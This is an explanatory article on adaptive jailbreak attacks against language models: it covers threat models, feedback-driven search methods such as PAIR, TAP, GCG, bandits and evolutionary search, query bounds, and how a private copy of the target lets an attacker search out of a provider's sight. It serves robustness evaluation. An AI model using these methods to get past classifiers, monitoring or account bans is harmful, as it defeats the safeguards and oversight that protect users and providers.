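# Adaptive jailbreaks with query access to a copy of the target model, and what they show about worst-case robustness

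## What is an adaptive jailbreak?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can produce text that their developers do not want, such as instructions for making a weapon or working malware. Developers therefore train the models to refuse some requests, and put filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content which those safeguards exist to prevent. An adaptive jailbreak is one found by working against a particular set of safeguards, using the responses to earlier prompts to write the next one. Most research on the subject is about measuring how well safeguards hold, and the result depends heavily on which attacks the developer tries. A safeguard can appear nearly perfect when the attacks are fixed in advance and nearly worthless when they adjust to the defence.

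The survey *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) puts the definition formally. Let $M$ be the safeguarded model and $P_{\text{harm}}$ a harmful request that $M$ would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to the request, and the model responds to the result:

$$P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}}), \qquad R = M(P_j), \qquad \text{success if } \mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{\text{harm}}) = \text{true}.$$

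The judge is a person or another model that decides whether the response $R$ fulfils the original request $P_{\text{harm}}$. It ignores $P_j$, because the transformation $T$ may have made the request unrecognisable. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of a set of harmful requests on which the attacker succeeds. A static attack fixes $T$ in advance, while an adaptive attacker keeps changing $T$ based on the defence and earlier responses.

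Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different but overlapping categories, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, defines a jailbreak by its goal of eliciting content that the model's safety training rules out. It defines a prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides the instructions of an application or a user because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. By these definitions, talking a shop's support bot into recommending a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak. Coaxing forbidden content out of a bare model is only a jailbreak, since there are no application instructions to override. A user who jailbreaks a model by overriding the application's instructions does both. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) instead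 distinguishes the two by who is attacking whom. The jailbreaker is typically the user, whereas an indirect injection arrives in a web page, email or document that the model retrieves while working for someone other than the attacker. Much the same search methods work against both kinds of defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used one general attack procedure for both, so evidence about injections often bears on jailbreaks too.

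### What the attacker has to get past

The target of a jailbreak is usually a whole system, of which the language model is one part.

Refusal training is the innermost layer. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings of its outputs, which makes harmful answers less likely. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can later try to re-enable the capabilities that this training suppressed. The knowledge often remains in the model, and the attacker has to find an input that the model does not refuse.

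The next layer is the system prompt, plain-language instructions that an application's developer places before the user's text. Classifiers come after that. These are separate models (or extra uses of the same one) that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a defence from the AI company Anthropic, uses an output classifier to check the answer as the model generates it and an input classifier to check the prompt, partly to catch attempts to get round the output classifier. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), tests an exchange classifier, which reads each piece of output with the conversation that led to it, because an answer can look harmless by itself but harmful next to the question.

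Current systems combine these layers. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* lists trained refusals, system-level safety classifiers, and offline detection with "threat disruption" as the safeguards against cyber abuse of its models. Offline detection may not stop a successful prompt, but it can get an attacker's account closed while the attacker is still searching for one.

Adding layers of defense helps less if they fail together. NIST warns that detection systems are themselves open to attack and may share failures with the model they monitor. Measuring how much a second filter adds therefore requires testing the whole system, because multiplying the error rates of the parts assumes that they fail independently.

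### Threat models and levels of access

A claim that a model is robust has no meaning without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the limits on those capabilities. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, claims about a defence are either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

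An attacker might want one forbidden answer or a universal jailbreak, which is a single prompt pattern that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Seemingly minor details can decide the outcome. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) lists several that researchers need to specify: whether the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt or only add to it, how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the attacker may change, whether images and audio count as inputs, and whether there is a system prompt.

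They illustrated this with a defence from the same year that came with a certified guarantee. The defence had a second language model inspect every possible substring of a prompt, and it refused the prompt if even one was judged harmful. Since the harmful instruction was always among the substrings, adding text around it could not hide it. Schwinn and colleagues reworded the instruction so that it no longer looked harmful, and added text, found by optimisation, that steered the target model back to the harmful answer. The inspecting model flagged neither part. The guarantee covered only attackers who leave the instruction unchanged, which real attackers don't have to do.

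An attacker's budget covers computing power and queries, meaning prompts sent to the target during the search. Researchers mostly refuse to limit computing power. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for problems as hard as those in cryptography, but not for attacks that need a few days on a cluster of graphics processors. A limit on queries can reflect a real obstacle, because a provider receives every query and can respond to it. NIST lists query caps and user bans among the available defences. An attacker who holds a copy of the target avoids that limit.

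Access determines what comes back from each query. The levels below run from least to most informative.

| Access | What the attacker observes | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing from the target; only public descriptions and other models | No-box |
| Block signal | One bit per prompt: passed or blocked | Decision-based black-box |
| Text | The answer itself, including the wording of a refusal | Generation-only black-box |
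| Scores | Numbers behind the result, such as a filter's confidence or the probability of each possible next token | Score-based black-box |
| Weights and gradients | The model's parameters and internal states, and how a small change to the input would shift any output | White-box |

When a prompt is blocked, the attacker learns that it failed. If the attacker also sees a score, they can tell by how much it failed and compare it with other failed prompts. With access to gradients, they can also see which changes to try.

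Real systems seldom fit a single row. NIST observes that query access varies both in how far users can control generation and in how much the provider returns, such as whether it includes token probabilities. A chatbot may return full text on ordinary questions but only a block once an output classifier intervenes, so the attacker gets only one bit of feedback on the answers the attacker wants. Researchers also use the names inconsistently. For this reason, Athalye and colleagues declined in 2018 to redefine "white-box" and "black-box" again, and instead listed what an attacker might have: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness at run time, and query access together with the type of output.

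An attacker can know how a defense works without having access to its internals. Someone who has read a full description of a filter but can only send it prompts has black-box access, and can still mount an adaptive attack.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Suppose a company collects 1,000 published jailbreaks, trains a filter on 800 of them, and tests it on the other 200. The filter blocks 198, so the measured attack success rate is 1%. An attacker then takes one of the blocked prompts, changes the framing, and sends it again. The filter blocks that too, so the attacker removes a phrase that might have triggered it, then tries a different pretext. On the fortieth attempt, the prompt gets through and the model answers.

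The 1% was calculated correctly, but the test measured how well the filter recognises prompts similar to those it was trained on. The 200 test prompts came from the same public collection as the 800 training prompts, and nobody had written any of them with this filter in mind. The person rewriting prompts is looking for text that the filter does not recognise, and every blocked prompt helps to narrow the search.

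An attack is properly adaptive only if the attacker studies the defence, guesses where it is weak, and chooses the search accordingly. Automating the attack is not enough. Nasr and colleagues complain that when developers of language-model defences do run optimisation attacks, they tend to apply a generic algorithm from an earlier paper unchanged. Such an algorithm responds to feedback from one prompt to the next, but if its objective does not suit the defence, it can use up its whole budget improving a score that has little to do with getting past that defence.

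This standard assumes that the attacker may study the defence. The justification is Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and holds that a system should stay secure even when the adversary knows how it works. In cryptography, the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and let the defender keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. This allows randomness that the defence draws afresh for each input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because the attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

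The secrets in a language-model system meet those conditions only in part. A system prompt is easy to replace but leaks. NIST cites work in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. A classifier's weights are much harder to extract through queries, but replacing them means training again. A provider may have good reason to keep both confidential, but it should not rely on that confidentiality when it claims that a safeguard works.

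### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers insist on adaptive testing because of what happened with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a neural network misclassifies them. Researchers began studying these images around 2013. They soon proposed defences, but attacks quickly broke them.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted in 2018, whose developers all claimed they could withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients. The standard attacks followed the gradient to find a change to the image that would make the classifier mislabel it. These defences left the attacker without a usable gradient, but such changes still existed. One defence converted each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, a step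 that has no useful derivative. In its developers' own evaluation, the strongest attack left the classifier 50% accurate. Athalye and colleagues ran the network unchanged but replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on changes to the image. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially. The two defences that held up as claimed both used adversarial training, in which developers generate attacks during training and teach the model to classify them correctly.

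"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" defines an adaptive attack as one "constructed after a defense has been completely specified", by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. Later work adopted this definition. If the developers then modify the defence, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive, and somebody has to design a new one against the new version.

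Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, even though the developers had tested almost all of them adaptively. Most of the defences added no robustness over an undefended classifier.

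The developers had tested their defences in good faith, but some had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to theirs. Others had optimised a quantity that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser might have failed. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried, and used only techniques already in the literature. No single strategy worked against all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be fully automated. More access did not always lead to a better attack, because a black-box search that used only scores or labels sometimes worked where gradients were hard to use.

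Attacks on text differ from attacks on images in two ways. An image attacker usually has to keep pixel changes within a numerical limit, while someone writing a jailbreak can write anything. Text also changes in discrete steps, which gradient methods handle badly. Schwinn and colleagues nevertheless warned in 2023 that language-model research was about to repeat the pattern of faulty evaluations. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published language-model defences and judged the state of adaptive testing to be worse than it had been for image classifiers a decade earlier.

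## How does feedback guide the search?

Most adaptive attacks on language models run the same loop but carry out its steps differently. Nasr and colleagues name the steps propose, score, select and update. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, sends them to the target and scores the results. The attacker then selects the candidates worth building on and updates whatever produces the next batch, which could be a pool of prompts, a conversation history or a model's weights. The loop repeats until a judge accepts an answer or the query budget runs out. Nasr and colleagues count human attackers as another version of this loop, because a person who rewrites a blocked prompt by hand goes through the same steps.

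Early in a search, nearly every prompt fails, so attackers usually score prompts on a measure that can change before any prompt succeeds, such as a filter's confidence or a judge model's rating of how close an answer comes to fulfilling the request.

A search will also exploit any mistake in the score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Google DeepMind. To improve an attacker model's instructions, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, which has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program or text and keeps the versions that score well. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the server, because the scoring rule counted a missing reply as a success. The researchers changed the rule to count it as a failure. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to rule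 out this kind of error.

### What writes the prompts, and what scores them

The simplest automated attacks use a second language model as the attacker. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, 2023), the attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge model rates the reply. If the prompt fails, the attacker model reads the prompt, the reply and the rating, then writes another prompt. Its weights don't change, so anything it learns during the attack is in the conversation history. PAIR needs only text from the target, so it can be used against almost any chatbot.

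An attack that keeps rewriting a single prompt can get stuck on a poor first idea. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) instead has the attacker model write several variants of a prompt, then variants of those. The algorithm prunes the branches that look unlikely to succeed, which saves queries for the rest.

An attack can also propose changes at random and use feedback only to decide which ones to keep. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used this method, called random search. It added a string of tokens to a fixed prompt, then repeatedly changed a few of those tokens at random, keeping a change if it raised the probability that the target's answer would open with agreement. The search relies entirely on that probability, so it works only where the target reveals token probabilities, and it can take thousands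 of steps.

An attacker with the weights can use gradients to decide which tokens to change. The best-known attack of this kind is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient). Even with gradients, it needs many queries. Nasr and colleagues put it at 512 queries for each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries to optimise one short string. They consider gradient attacks on text unreliable for now, because a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on a model's behaviour. They recommend methods that work on the text directly.

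Evolutionary search keeps a pool of prompts, alters or combines them, and builds the next generation from the best-scoring ones. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model suggests the alterations. The score can come from a model other than the target. In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) use the internal states of a separate open model to estimate how likely a prompt is to be refused. They found that different models largely agree on which prompts call for refusal, with rank correlations often close to 0.9, so the estimate is informative about a target whose internals the attacker can't access. The attacker can then concentrate on promising candidates without querying the target to rank them. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 84% on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with 25 queries per request.

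Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. The model proposes prompts and receives a score for each, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights to make high-scoring kinds of prompt more likely. Because the weights keep what the attacker learned, it can use that on later requests, which PAIR's conversation history does not allow.

### A lock with twenty switches

A toy problem shows how much difference a score can make. Suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches, and exactly one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings opens it. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each failure rules out a single setting, and trying the settings one by one takes about 524,000 guesses on average.

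Now suppose the lock displays how many switches are in the right position. The searcher tries any setting and notes the number. Flipping one switch raises the number by one if the new position is right and lowers it by one if it is wrong. After flipping 19 different switches, one per query, the searcher knows the right position of each and can work out the last one from the first number. This takes 20 queries, including the initial setting, and the 21st opens the lock.

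The display helps because it shows partial progress, which not every score does. If it showed only whether the number of correct switches was odd or even, every flip would change it, right or wrong, and the searcher would learn nothing after the first reading. An attacker who optimises a poor proxy for success has a similar problem. Prompts are also harder to search than switches because the effect of one word depends on the others, so a change that helped one version of a prompt may have no effect on the next, or make it worse.

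### How many queries does an attack need?

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, try to generalise this into a lower bound on the number of queries. Let $T$ be a hidden property that the attacker wants to learn, and $Z$ whatever the attacker observes in reply to one query $X$. The mutual information $I(Z;T)$ is the number of bits by which seeing $Z$ reduces the attacker's uncertainty about $T$, on average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability of failure that the attacker will tolerate, and $N_{\min}(\varepsilon)$ the smallest number of queries that achieves it. Their main theorem is

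$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}}, \qquad I_{\max} = \sup_x I(Z;T \mid X=x),$$

where $I_{\max}$ is the most that a reply to any single query can leak. The theorem allows each query to depend on all earlier replies. It assumes that $T$ stays fixed during the attack, and that each reply depends only on the query, on $T$, and on fresh randomness.

As printed, the formula fails in simple cases. Let $T$ be the result of a fair coin toss, and suppose one reply reveals it without error. That reply leaks one bit, so one query is enough for certainty, but with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the formula gives about ten. The proof wrongly drops the attacker's initial uncertainty about $T$. The information an attacker needs depends on the number of possibilities to distinguish, which $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ does not measure.

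Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for a property with $K$ possible values, using Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates error rates to information. This version is safer to use:

$$N_{\min}(\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

The numerator is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one of $K$ equally likely values, and the denominator is the number of bits each reply supplies. The derivation assumes that, given $T$, the replies are independent draws from the same distribution, which fits an attacker who keeps asking the same kind of question. For an adaptive attacker, the denominator must be the most bits any reply can leak, whatever the attacker has already seen.

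For the lock, $K = 2^{20}$, and a display with 21 possible readings can supply at most $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits per query. Even for an attacker who tolerates no error, the bound is 19/4.4, which rounds up to five queries. The switch-by-switch method takes up to 21, and the bound does not show that a five-query method exists.

Without the display, there are only two possible replies, so each can supply at most one bit. The first guess yields only about 0.00002 bits, because the searcher already knew that the lock would almost certainly stay shut. A filter that blocks nearly everything an attacker sends leaks very little information for the same reason.

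Applying the bound to jailbreaks requires deciding what $T$ represents. Kaneko and Baldwin let $T$ be a flag for whether the attack succeeds. But a jailbreaker needs to find a prompt that works, so it makes more sense to let $T$ stand for which of $K$ candidate prompts works, like the settings of the lock. A real model probably has many working prompts, in which case random guessing will find one sooner than the bound for a single correct answer suggests.

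The experiments support the general relationship better than the theorem does. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models in three ways: jailbreaking them, extracting their system prompts, and recovering text the researchers had made them unlearn. They varied whether the attacker saw only the answer, or also the token probabilities, the model's written reasoning, or both. On a logarithmic plot of queries against estimated leakage, a slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the queries needed. The adaptive attacks, PAIR and GCG, gave average slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Blind paraphrasing, which ignores the replies, gave slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. The attacks needed about a thousand queries to succeed with answers alone, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the full reasoning.

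These figures are somewhat uncertain because the researchers could only estimate the leakage, by training a neural network to put a lower limit on it. GCG also normally relies on gradients, which were not among the signals whose leakage they varied. I would not use the results to calculate a safe query limit for a real product, but they suggest that hiding token probabilities and reasoning slows an attack.

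### Feedback and mere repetition

A search that succeeds on its thousandth query may have learned nothing from the first 999. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

If an attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 1,000 independent tries have a $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$ chance of producing at least one success. About 3,000 tries raise that chance to 95%. The attacker needs a judge to recognise a success but otherwise ignores the replies.

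Repeating an attack helps only if something varies randomly between attempts. The variation can come from the attacker model, which writes a different prompt each time, or from the target, which usually samples its answers at random. A defence can add more randomness. Kramár and colleagues point out that attackers can keep querying a filter that makes random decisions until one goes their way, and they count this as a reason to prefer deterministic filters.

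A high success rate after many queries is weak evidence that feedback helped. A fair test compares the attacker with the same model given the same number of queries on the same requests, but no information from earlier attempts.

### Attacks that report a gain from feedback

In 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% success on 50 harmful requests, using attacks partly based on random search, against every model in their main comparison, including GPT-4o and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The best earlier result for the largest Llama 2 model was 38%, though on different requests. Random search accounted for only some of these successes. A fixed, hand-written prompt was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Anthropic did not provide token probabilities for its Claude models, so the researchers either reused a prompt that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo or used a feature that let them write the start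 of the model's answer.

When the attack used search, as on Llama 2 and GPT-4o, it started the search for a harder request from a string that had worked on an easier one. This made the search faster and more successful on many models, which independent restarts could not have done. All of these models are now old, and the results are weak evidence about current ones.

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison. The researchers started from a public collection of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 jailbreak tactics. An existing method combines these at random and has an attacker model write a prompt from each combination. Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a bandit, an algorithm that learns which options work while still trying new ones. A small neural network predicts how well each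 of 500 random combinations will do, the attacker model uses the most promising one, and the network learns from the judge's verdict. Combinations that have already succeeded are excluded, so the network has to generalise to similar ones.

They ran 10,000 trials against each of three open models, using one bandit setting that favoured exploration and another that favoured what had already worked. The table gives the share of trials that succeeded.

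| Target | Random combination | Bandit, more exploration | Bandit, more exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

The success rate more than doubled only in the setting that favoured exploitation. Feedback clearly helped, since both methods drew on the same material. But the bandit chose the harmful request as well as the tactic, so it could raise its score by choosing requests that the target refuses less often. The table therefore does not show how much better the bandit became at getting the target to comply with a given request.

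The same group also tested the bandit on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and found a jailbreak for nearly every one. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* reports that the test allowed up to 150 attempts per request, after 10,000 training trials. Repetition alone can produce a high success rate, since a method that works on 2% of independent tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150.

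An attack with fewer queries can rely less on luck. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) reports 89.8% success with only 10 queries per request. Its judge model returns probabilities for several questions, such as whether the answer engages with the request and how specific it is. The attack runs several conversations in parallel. It refines a prompt that is improving, switches strategy when progress stops, and restarts stuck conversations from the best point any conversation has reached.

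The 89.8% is an average over five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and two sets of 100 requests. TAP averaged about 80% in the same settings. On three closed models the new method averaged 54.3%, against 48.0% for TAP, and the results ranged from 78% on GPT-4.1-mini to 19% on Claude Haiku 5.5.

It is hard to tell how much of the new method's lead comes from feedback, because the rival attacks also use feedback and the comparison includes no attack that relies on plain repetition. After five queries, the new method already led by 12 to 14 percentage points on three of the open models. It runs more than five conversations in parallel, so if they take turns, no reply has influenced any of the first five queries. In that case, the early lead would have to come from better opening strategies or from the judge picking the best of the five answers.

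On Claude Haiku 5.5, success rose from 14% after five queries to 31% after forty. If every request had the same chance of success on each independent try, 14% after five would imply about 70% after forty. Some requests probably succeed easily while others hardly ever do, so the average can mislead, and extra queries mostly go to the hard requests.

*JailbreakSkill* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of the attack's material from the effect of its learning. The method has 16 ready-made attack skills and a planner that picks up to 10 of them for each request. It reached 72.0% on AdvBench, another common set of harmful requests, and 68.1% on HarmBench, compared with 70.9% and 54.6% for TAP. The researchers also recorded how each skill did by itself and calculated what a random order would have achieved. They call the planner's ordering a "useful lightweight heuristic", which seems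 fair. If three of the 16 skills work on a request, 10 tries in random order will include at least one of them 96% of the time. Ordering matters more when only one skill works, because a random order then misses it 37.5% of the time.

### An experiment in which feedback did not help

Kramár and colleagues took 100 requests for help with cyberattacks and gave an attacker model ten turns to get each one past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer from the target. After each turn, the attacker model received feedback on whether the prompt had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. They repeated the procedure 20 times for each request.

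An attempt counted as a success only if the answer was at least as harmful as the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request. This prevented the attacker model from succeeding by turning the request into something harmless.

To estimate what repetition would achieve, they looked only at first turns. If $M$ of the 20 first turns succeeded on a request, then $T$ independent first turns would succeed at least once with probability

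$$P_{\text{indep}} = 1-\left(1-\frac{M}{20}\right)^{T},$$

where $T$ is now the number of turns. With four successes in 20, for example, ten tries would give 89%. Added up over the 100 requests, repetition beat the adaptive attack at every length from two turns to ten. The formula if anything understates repetition, because it assigns no chance at all to a request that failed in all 20 first turns, however many more tries it gets.

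Kramár and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker model's instructions. The success rate of a single turn rose from 20% to 26%, but repeating the improved first turn still worked better than continuing the conversation. In a last variant, they also gave the attacker model three random successes and failures from other runs, which put the adaptive attack ahead by a negligible margin. They concluded that the extra complexity was not worth it and used single-turn attacks for their main results. They add that this does not contradict the original work on PAIR, which did not include this comparison.

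### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the attacker model in the Gemini experiment had little to learn from. It received two yes-or-no signals per turn, for at most ten turns. Random search gets thousands of numerical scores, which reflect small changes. The bandit also learned from simple verdicts, but it had 10,000 of them and could apply what it learned from one request to others.

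A second difference is where the learning accumulates. AlphaEvolve's improvement from 20% to 26% came from feedback, since it kept the instructions that scored well. So feedback in the Gemini experiment helped when it shaped the attacker's general approach, but not within a single conversation. The bandit and the reuse of strings in the 2024 work also applied results from earlier requests to later ones.

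Failed attempts may even hinder the search. An attacker model that is shown its own failures may keep producing variations on them, whereas a fresh start can lead to a different idea. This would fit with Zymet and colleagues' observation that earlier trial-and-error attacks found a narrow range of jailbreaks. It would also fit with the tests by Tan and colleagues, where TAP averaged 72.6% on the open models with AdvBench and PAIR averaged 58.8%. But none of these experiments isolated this effect, and TAP differs from PAIR in other ways.

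How much feedback helps probably depends most on the starting success rate. If a first attempt works 20% of the time, ten repeats will usually produce a success, so feedback adds little. But if it works once in a million times, even a thousand repeats will almost always fail, and the attacker needs a score that measures progress before the first success. Attackers need such a score most against well-defended systems, which also tend to return the least information, often only that a request was blocked. An attacker can make up for that with more queries, which is far easier on a private copy than on a system that its provider monitors.

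## What does a copy of the target add?

An attacker with a private copy of the target can search for a jailbreak without the provider seeing, then send the live system only the finished prompt. How well this works depends on how closely the copy matches the target. An exact copy has the same weights and safeguards as the target. A replica is rebuilt from what the attacker knows about the target, so it matches only in part. A surrogate is a different model used as a stand-in. Researchers call it transfer when a prompt found on one system also works on another.

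### Who can hold a copy

The developer always has an exact copy of the target and can lift the limits it sets for customers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of adaptive attacks that Google DeepMind runs continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that targets the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. While developing an attack, the attacker model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the actions and written reasoning the agent would produce in response. The attacker model revises the draft and repeats this several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI also trained the attacker model with reinforcement learning.

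The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users of the live agent. The company hopes this advantage will let it find weaknesses before anyone else does. It says the attacker model steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, using some strategies that had not come up in human testing or outside reports. But it gives no success rates with or without the simulator, so readers can't tell how much the simulator helped.

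A developer can also give outside testers a copy, or an account on the live system without the usual restrictions. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that an automated attack got past two companies' production classifiers using accounts exempt from bans. The attack received one bit of feedback per query and took about 660,000 queries for one company and 800,000 for the other. An account exempt from bans gives a tester much of what a copy would, although the provider still sees every query.

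Anyone can download an exact copy of an open-weight model, but they rarely have an exact copy of a product built on it, because the company that runs the product adds a system prompt and filters. Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same problem unless they also steal the system prompt and filters used with it.

Attackers who hold the model's weights don't need a jailbreak to get forbidden text, because they can retrain the model to stop refusing. If they jailbreak their copy instead, it gives them the text, so they don't need to replay the prompt on the live system. Replaying it matters when the live system can do something the copy can't. A prompt injection, for example, has to work on the agent that reads the victim's email. Replaying also matters when attackers have only a weaker surrogate and want the target's better answer.

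### What an exact copy removes and what it leaves out

The provider of a live system sets the price of a query, limits how many each customer can send, sees every failed attempt, and can close the account. An attacker with an exact copy faces none of these constraints, and can send thousands of crude prompts that any monitor would notice, then test a promising one a hundred times before using it on the live system.

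An attacker with a copy of the target still has to pay for computing. GCG, for example, makes 256,000 queries to produce one short string. Cost can stop even well-equipped researchers. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), researchers trained an attacker model to carry out prompt injections against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, but they could not afford to do the same against GPT-5.6-Sol, which is more robust and considerably more expensive to query.

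A copy may not come with gradients. A tester who can only send it prompts and read the answers has black-box access without the usual limits. Lacking gradients may be a small handicap. Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (*Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, 2024) point out that gradients are a rather weak signal in attacks on text, which is why GCG combines them with trial and error. They built a version that ignores gradients and needs only moderately more queries, which someone with a copy can easily run.

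The copy also lacks anything that exists only in the live deployment, such as secrets the provider generates at random when the system starts or a request arrives, and the history of the attacker's account. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may add some of them to the model's context, and the provider may already have flagged the account.

### Why a copy should be the strongest black-box position

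The argument is that whatever an attacker could learn from live queries, they could also learn on an exact copy. Suppose a live attacker follows some rule for choosing each prompt on the basis of the replies so far. For any prompt $x$, let $S(x)$ be the probability distribution of the live system's replies, and $C(x)$ the distribution of the copy's replies. If

$$C(x) = S(x) \quad \text{for every prompt } x,$$

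and each reply depends only on the prompt and on fresh randomness, then the rule produces the same sequences of prompts and replies on the copy, with the same probabilities. A rule that finds a jailbreak within 1,000 live queries 30% of the time will do so within 1,000 queries to the copy 30% of the time. The attacker with the copy can then carry on to 100,000.

The attacker still has to send the finished prompt to the live target. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that prompt $x$ succeeds on a single try. If the target answers deterministically, $q(x)$ is either 0 or 1, and a prompt that worked on the copy will work on the live target. If the target samples its answers, a prompt may have worked on the copy by luck. The attacker can run each candidate prompt many times on the copy to estimate $q(x)$, then choose one with a high value.

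*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of a public competition, gives some idea of how often a replay works. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least 50% of the time. If each replay succeeds with probability $q = 0.5$, at least one of three independent replays succeeds with probability $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$.

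Because of randomness, an attacker with a copy and a single live attempt can also do worse than one who searches live for a long time. Suppose no prompt has a $q$ above 0.001. An attacker who sends the live system 1,000 prompts with $q = 0.001$ has a 63% chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds the best of these prompts on a copy and replays it once has only a 0.1% chance. A fair comparison would allow both attackers the same number of live prompts. The attacker with the copy then can't do worse, because they could ignore the copy and search live.

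The stronger claim, that a few live submissions are enough after a long search on the copy, depends on four premises. The copy must be faithful, and the target must not change before the replay. The live system must not contain a lasting secret that the copy lacks, and it must treat the attacker's account the same way the copy treats its user.

### When the premises fail

Copies often leave out part of the deployed system. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced GCG, describes an apparent content filter that Anthropic's Claude 2 had in its chat interface but not in its developer API. An attacker who developed a prompt through the API would have had the right model, but the chat interface could still have blocked it. Someone searching in the chat interface would have encountered the filter early and started working around it.

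An attack on one component can look much more successful than the same attack on the whole target, and this problem also affects developers' own tests. Shi and colleagues tested Gemini directly in a controlled environment, and they note that real deployments have additional guardrails that affect how often the attacks succeed.

The target may also change between the search and the replay. After OpenAI's attacker model found a new class of injections, the company trained a new version of its Atlas agent against them and gave it to all users. Anyone searching for attacks on a copy of the old version would then have been working on an outdated target. Anthropic warned in 2026 that the cybersecurity classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model "might change over time" in response to feedback. An attacker querying the live model sees the effect of such a change in the next reply, while one with an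 old copy learns of it only when the replay fails. The old prompt may still be a good starting point, but repairing it takes live queries or a new copy.

However, changes to the live system can hurt an attacker who queries it more than one who has a copy. Hayase and colleagues' attack scored prompts by the probability of the desired answer. Around September 2023, OpenAI removed the feature that gave this probability directly. The researchers reconstructed it from other features at a higher cost, but in March 2024 OpenAI changed one of those too. These changes would not have affected a copy that returned token probabilities.

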